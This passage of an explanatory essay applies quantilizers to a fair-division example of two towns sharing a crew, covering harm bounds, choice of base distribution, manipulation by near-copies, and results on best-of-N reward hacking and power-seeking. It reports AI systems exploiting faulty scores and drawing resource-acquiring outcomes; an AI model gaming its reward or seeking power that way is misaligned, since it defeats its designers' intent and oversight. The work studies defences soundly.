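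According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, no other strategy does better within the same limit on harm. If no policy may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, a planner gets the highest expected score by giving the best policies that full increase until the probabilities add up to 1. The limit has to apply to every policy because, as Carey explains in *When to use quantilization*, all the hidden harm might lie in a single policy that a strategy makes much more likely.

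A canonical rule returns one policy with certainty. If that policy had a base probability of one in a million, its harm could, in the worst case, be a million times the base distribution's expected harm. A powerful planner that searches for the highest score is more likely to come close to that worst case than a simple published rule is. The simple rule does not search for harmful policies, and the parties can study the policy it returns before they adopt it.

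The bound weakens if hidden benefits can offset harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a base distribution whose unmeasured effects do at most k net harm on average, although any one policy may have hidden benefits of up to c. The quantilizer may then do as much as k/q + (1 − q)c/q net harm, or 10k + 9c when q is 0.1, because the average may have looked acceptable only due to the hidden benefits of policies that the quantilizer rejects. If hidden benefits have no limit, copying the base distribution is the only strategy that keeps any guarantee. The towns would therefore have to estimate harms separately from benefits, and could not rely on past dispatching having worked out well overall.

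### What happens to the two towns

Suppose the base distribution makes every split of the crew's time equally likely. The verifier uses the Nash rule, and the planner draws from the splits that pass.

| Tolerance ε | Accepted shares for Ashby | q | Limit on harm, as a multiple of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.01 | 100 |
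| 0.0001% | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The average split is even in every row, so the planner can no longer favour Ashby. But the payoff range is √ε and the multiple is 1/√ε, so tightening the tolerance ε reduces the range and raises the multiple by the same factor.

Suppose one policy in a thousand under the base distribution would exhaust the crew. If exhaustion is unrelated to the split, the risk is still one in a thousand after the draw. In the worst case, every exhausting policy passes the test, and the risk is 1 per cent with a tolerance of 1 per cent and 10 per cent with a tolerance of 0.01 per cent. In the last row it reaches 100 per cent, so the bound no longer protects the crew.

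The bound weakens much faster with more parties. If n towns share the crew and every division of its time is equally likely, the accepted divisions form a small region in n − 1 dimensions, and each extra dimension makes them a smaller part of the whole. For a tolerance on the product of the payoffs, the approximate limits are:

| Towns | Multiple at ε = 1% | Multiple at ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
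| 3 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 29,000 | 300 million |
| 10 | 110 billion | 10²⁰ |

Ten towns would get no useful protection from this base distribution. They would need one that already gives most of its probability to fairly even divisions.

### Who chooses the base distribution

The meaning of "equally likely" depends on how one describes the policies. The towns could treat all schedules, rather than all shares, as equally likely. For a policy covering 1,000 shifts, this amounts to tossing a coin for each shift. Ashby then gets between 450 and 550 shifts about 99.9 per cent of the time, so q is almost 1 and the draw adds almost no risk. Even at a tolerance of 0.01 per cent, q is about 0.27 and the multiple is below 4, compared with 100 when all shares are equally likely.

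The coin-toss schedules have a lower multiple but are not necessarily safer. They move the crew to the other town after half of the shifts on average, and if those moves exhaust the crew, most of the base distribution is already harmful. The towns need the product of the multiple and the base distribution's expected harm to be small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs and two faulty scores. With a score that overrates rare, poor outputs, mild optimisation raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before stronger optimisation lowers it. With a score that overrates an already common output, optimisation lowers the average true reward from the start.

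Whoever writes the list of policies can also influence the draw by adding near-copies. Suppose the plans give Ashby shares of the crew's time spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. If each plan that gives Ashby more than half is listed in nine versions that differ only in the radio call signs, and every other plan is listed once, a plan that gives Ashby more than half will be drawn 90 per cent of the time, and Ashby's average share will be 0.52. Near-copies of a dangerous plan would raise its probability in the same way. *Explained simply quantilizers* says a quantilizer should be safe because it chooses among many mild actions and few extreme ones, but this holds only if the list has many mild entries and few extreme ones.

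Whether the list contains actions or outcomes matters even more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a humanoid robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The first falls over and does nothing else, while the second might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Drawing uniformly from a robot's movements is therefore fairly safe, but drawing uniformly from everything it could bring about is not. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies its theory of power-seeking to quantilizers that draw uniformly from possible outcomes. If most of those outcomes require the AI to acquire resources first, a uniform draw will usually select one that does.

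As with a canonical rule, the parties can limit this discretion by agreeing in advance on a base distribution that treats the towns alike. They can also test the distribution, because the bound depends only on the average harm under it. To keep the risk of exhaustion below 1 per cent with a multiple of 10, the base risk has to be below 0.1 per cent. If 3,000 policies drawn at random from the base distribution all turn out safe in simulation, the towns can be about 95 per cent confident that the base risk is that low. With a multiple of 100, they would need 30,000 policies. The towns do not have to find the worst policy, as they would if a maximiser were going to search for it. However, they can only test for exhaustion they are able to recognise, so the test misses harms that nobody has thought of.

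Past human decisions are the most obvious source for a base distribution, and an AI system would have to learn it from examples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model and conditioning on a good result, though it questions how much safety this would add. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that an imitator with limited data gives some probability to bizarre actions, because its data can't rule out that a person would take them, and an optimiser can exploit those actions. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives probability only to actions it is confident a person might take, and otherwise asks for help. Its theorems concern planners that are penalised for straying from the base distribution, but a quantilizer would have the same problem if its imitator were more harmful than the people it learned from.

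### The cost of making the draw

The simplest way to draw from the accepted policies is to draw from the base distribution until a policy passes. This takes 1/q tries on average, so the two towns need about ten tries at a tolerance of 1 per cent and a hundred at 0.01 per cent. In their case the planner can avoid repeated tries by drawing Ashby's share directly from the accepted interval. For larger convex problems it can use a random walk that stays inside the accepted set. With ten towns, the planner could use such a walk to avoid 110 billion tries, but the multiple on harm would still be 110 billion, because it depends on q and not on how the planner finds the policy.

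Sampling is harder for yes-or-no problems, because finding even one accepted plan may take hours of branch and bound, and shuffling the solver's input does not produce a fair sample, as the kidney experiments showed. Exact sampling is still sometimes practical. The program that gives every valid citizens' panel the same chance of selection worked on most of the real pools its designers tried.

The verifier can confirm that a policy passes, but not that the planner drew it at random. So the planner must use public random numbers and accept the first policy that passes, just as the organisers of a citizens' assembly have to accept the first panel they draw.

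### Experiments and later theory

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a score that left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and move forward. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and Carey compared them with one program that imitated all the demonstrations and another that maximised the score.

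The maximiser exploited the faulty score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed it. On the hopping task, the quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation, but the less selective ones barely improved on it. On the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers may have fallen short partly because they had to learn from a limited number of recordings, while the theorem assumes an exact draw.

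Most of the newer evidence concerns a related method called best-of-N, in which a model generates N candidates and a scoring program keeps the one with the highest score. The expected harm has a similar bound of at most N times the base level, because a candidate can win only if the model generates it at least once, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Developers use best-of-N widely with language models, so results about it show what happens in real systems as N grows.

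*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality often improves at first and then declines as selection gets stricter, and gives methods for finding the turning point. The towns could use these methods only for harms they can measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and stricter selection makes the result worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) develops an alternative that uses rejection sampling and a penalty to keep the choice from concentrating on a few candidates.

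The design in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) is closest to a planner with a verifier. The usual method removes candidates that fail a learned safety test, then picks the top scorer among the rest. The paper replaces that last step with a random draw that weights each candidate based on how far its score exceeds a threshold. It proves a limit on how concentrated the draw can be relative to the candidates that pass the test, so the limit does not cover the extra risk when only a small part of the base distribution passes.

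*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as a robot's control program considered more candidate actions, it increasingly picked ones whose scores were too high. The researchers tried drawing one of 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be drawn, in ten repetitions of 60 test cases. They describe the improvement as modest, and no single degree of randomness worked best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

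Marklund and colleagues provide some theoretical support for limited optimisation. In their model, a sufficiently capable AI that maximises a fixed, imperfect goal tends to cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe but useless. They prove that a small amount of optimisation, starting from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, can do better than random behaviour. A suitable amount exists for some imperfect goal, but a designer would still have to find it.

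Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers would lose a lot of performance because they restrict all of an agent's planning, and that they are unlikely to be worth it. That objection is weaker for parties that have already agreed to accept any policy within 1 per cent of the optimum, since a random draw among those policies cannot lose them more than 1 per cent. They would lose more if they had to loosen the tolerance to get a useful bound. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

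### Fair chances and fair results

A random draw can treat the parties equally beforehand and still leave them unequal afterwards. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and all splits equally likely, each town expects half of the crew's time, but after the draw one town is ahead by an average of 5 percentage points. This may be tolerable for an ambulance. The two firms with ten hours of machine time could do much worse. Under the unweighted sum with a tolerance of 3 points, all four of their plans pass, and a draw with equal chances gives these results:

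| Draw | Average for A | Average for B | Chance that one firm gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four plans | 48.5 | 49 | 50% |
| The two plans that pass a 3% test under the Nash rule | 48.5 | 49 | 0% |

Both draws have the same average payoff, so a firm that looks only at expected payoffs has no reason to prefer either. A cautious firm would strongly prefer the draw between two plans. If A values points by their square root, so that each additional point matters less, it would value that draw the same as about 48 guaranteed points, and the draw among four plans the same as about 35. The parties could reply that a properly measured payoff should already include a party's dislike of risk. That works if they agree on such a measure before bargaining, but it would also change which policy the Nash rule selects.

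Drawing a new policy every week would even out most of the luck, as it did with the dispatcher's random errors. But MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the increases in probability from each draw can multiply. Suppose one weekly plan in a hundred skips the ambulance's maintenance, and skipping it three weeks in a row causes a breakdown. Under the base distribution, this happens in one in a million three-week periods. If each weekly draw makes such plans ten times as likely, it happens in one in a thousand. A single draw for all three weeks, with the same q, keeps the chance to at most one in a hundred thousand, but the towns must live with its result for longer.

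The towns can avoid much of this conflict by fixing the payoffs and drawing everything else at random. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes AI agents that meet several targets on average without maximising anything, and the parties' payoffs could serve as the targets. The towns can go further and require exactly 500 of the 1,000 shifts each. About 2.5 per cent of the coin-toss schedules meet this requirement, so drawing only from those makes each one about 40 times as likely as it was under coin tosses. Neither town then depends on luck for its share, and the planner cannot search for the schedule that hides the most harm. The two firms have no plan that splits the payoffs evenly, so they would have to accept the luck of the draw or compensate each other afterwards.
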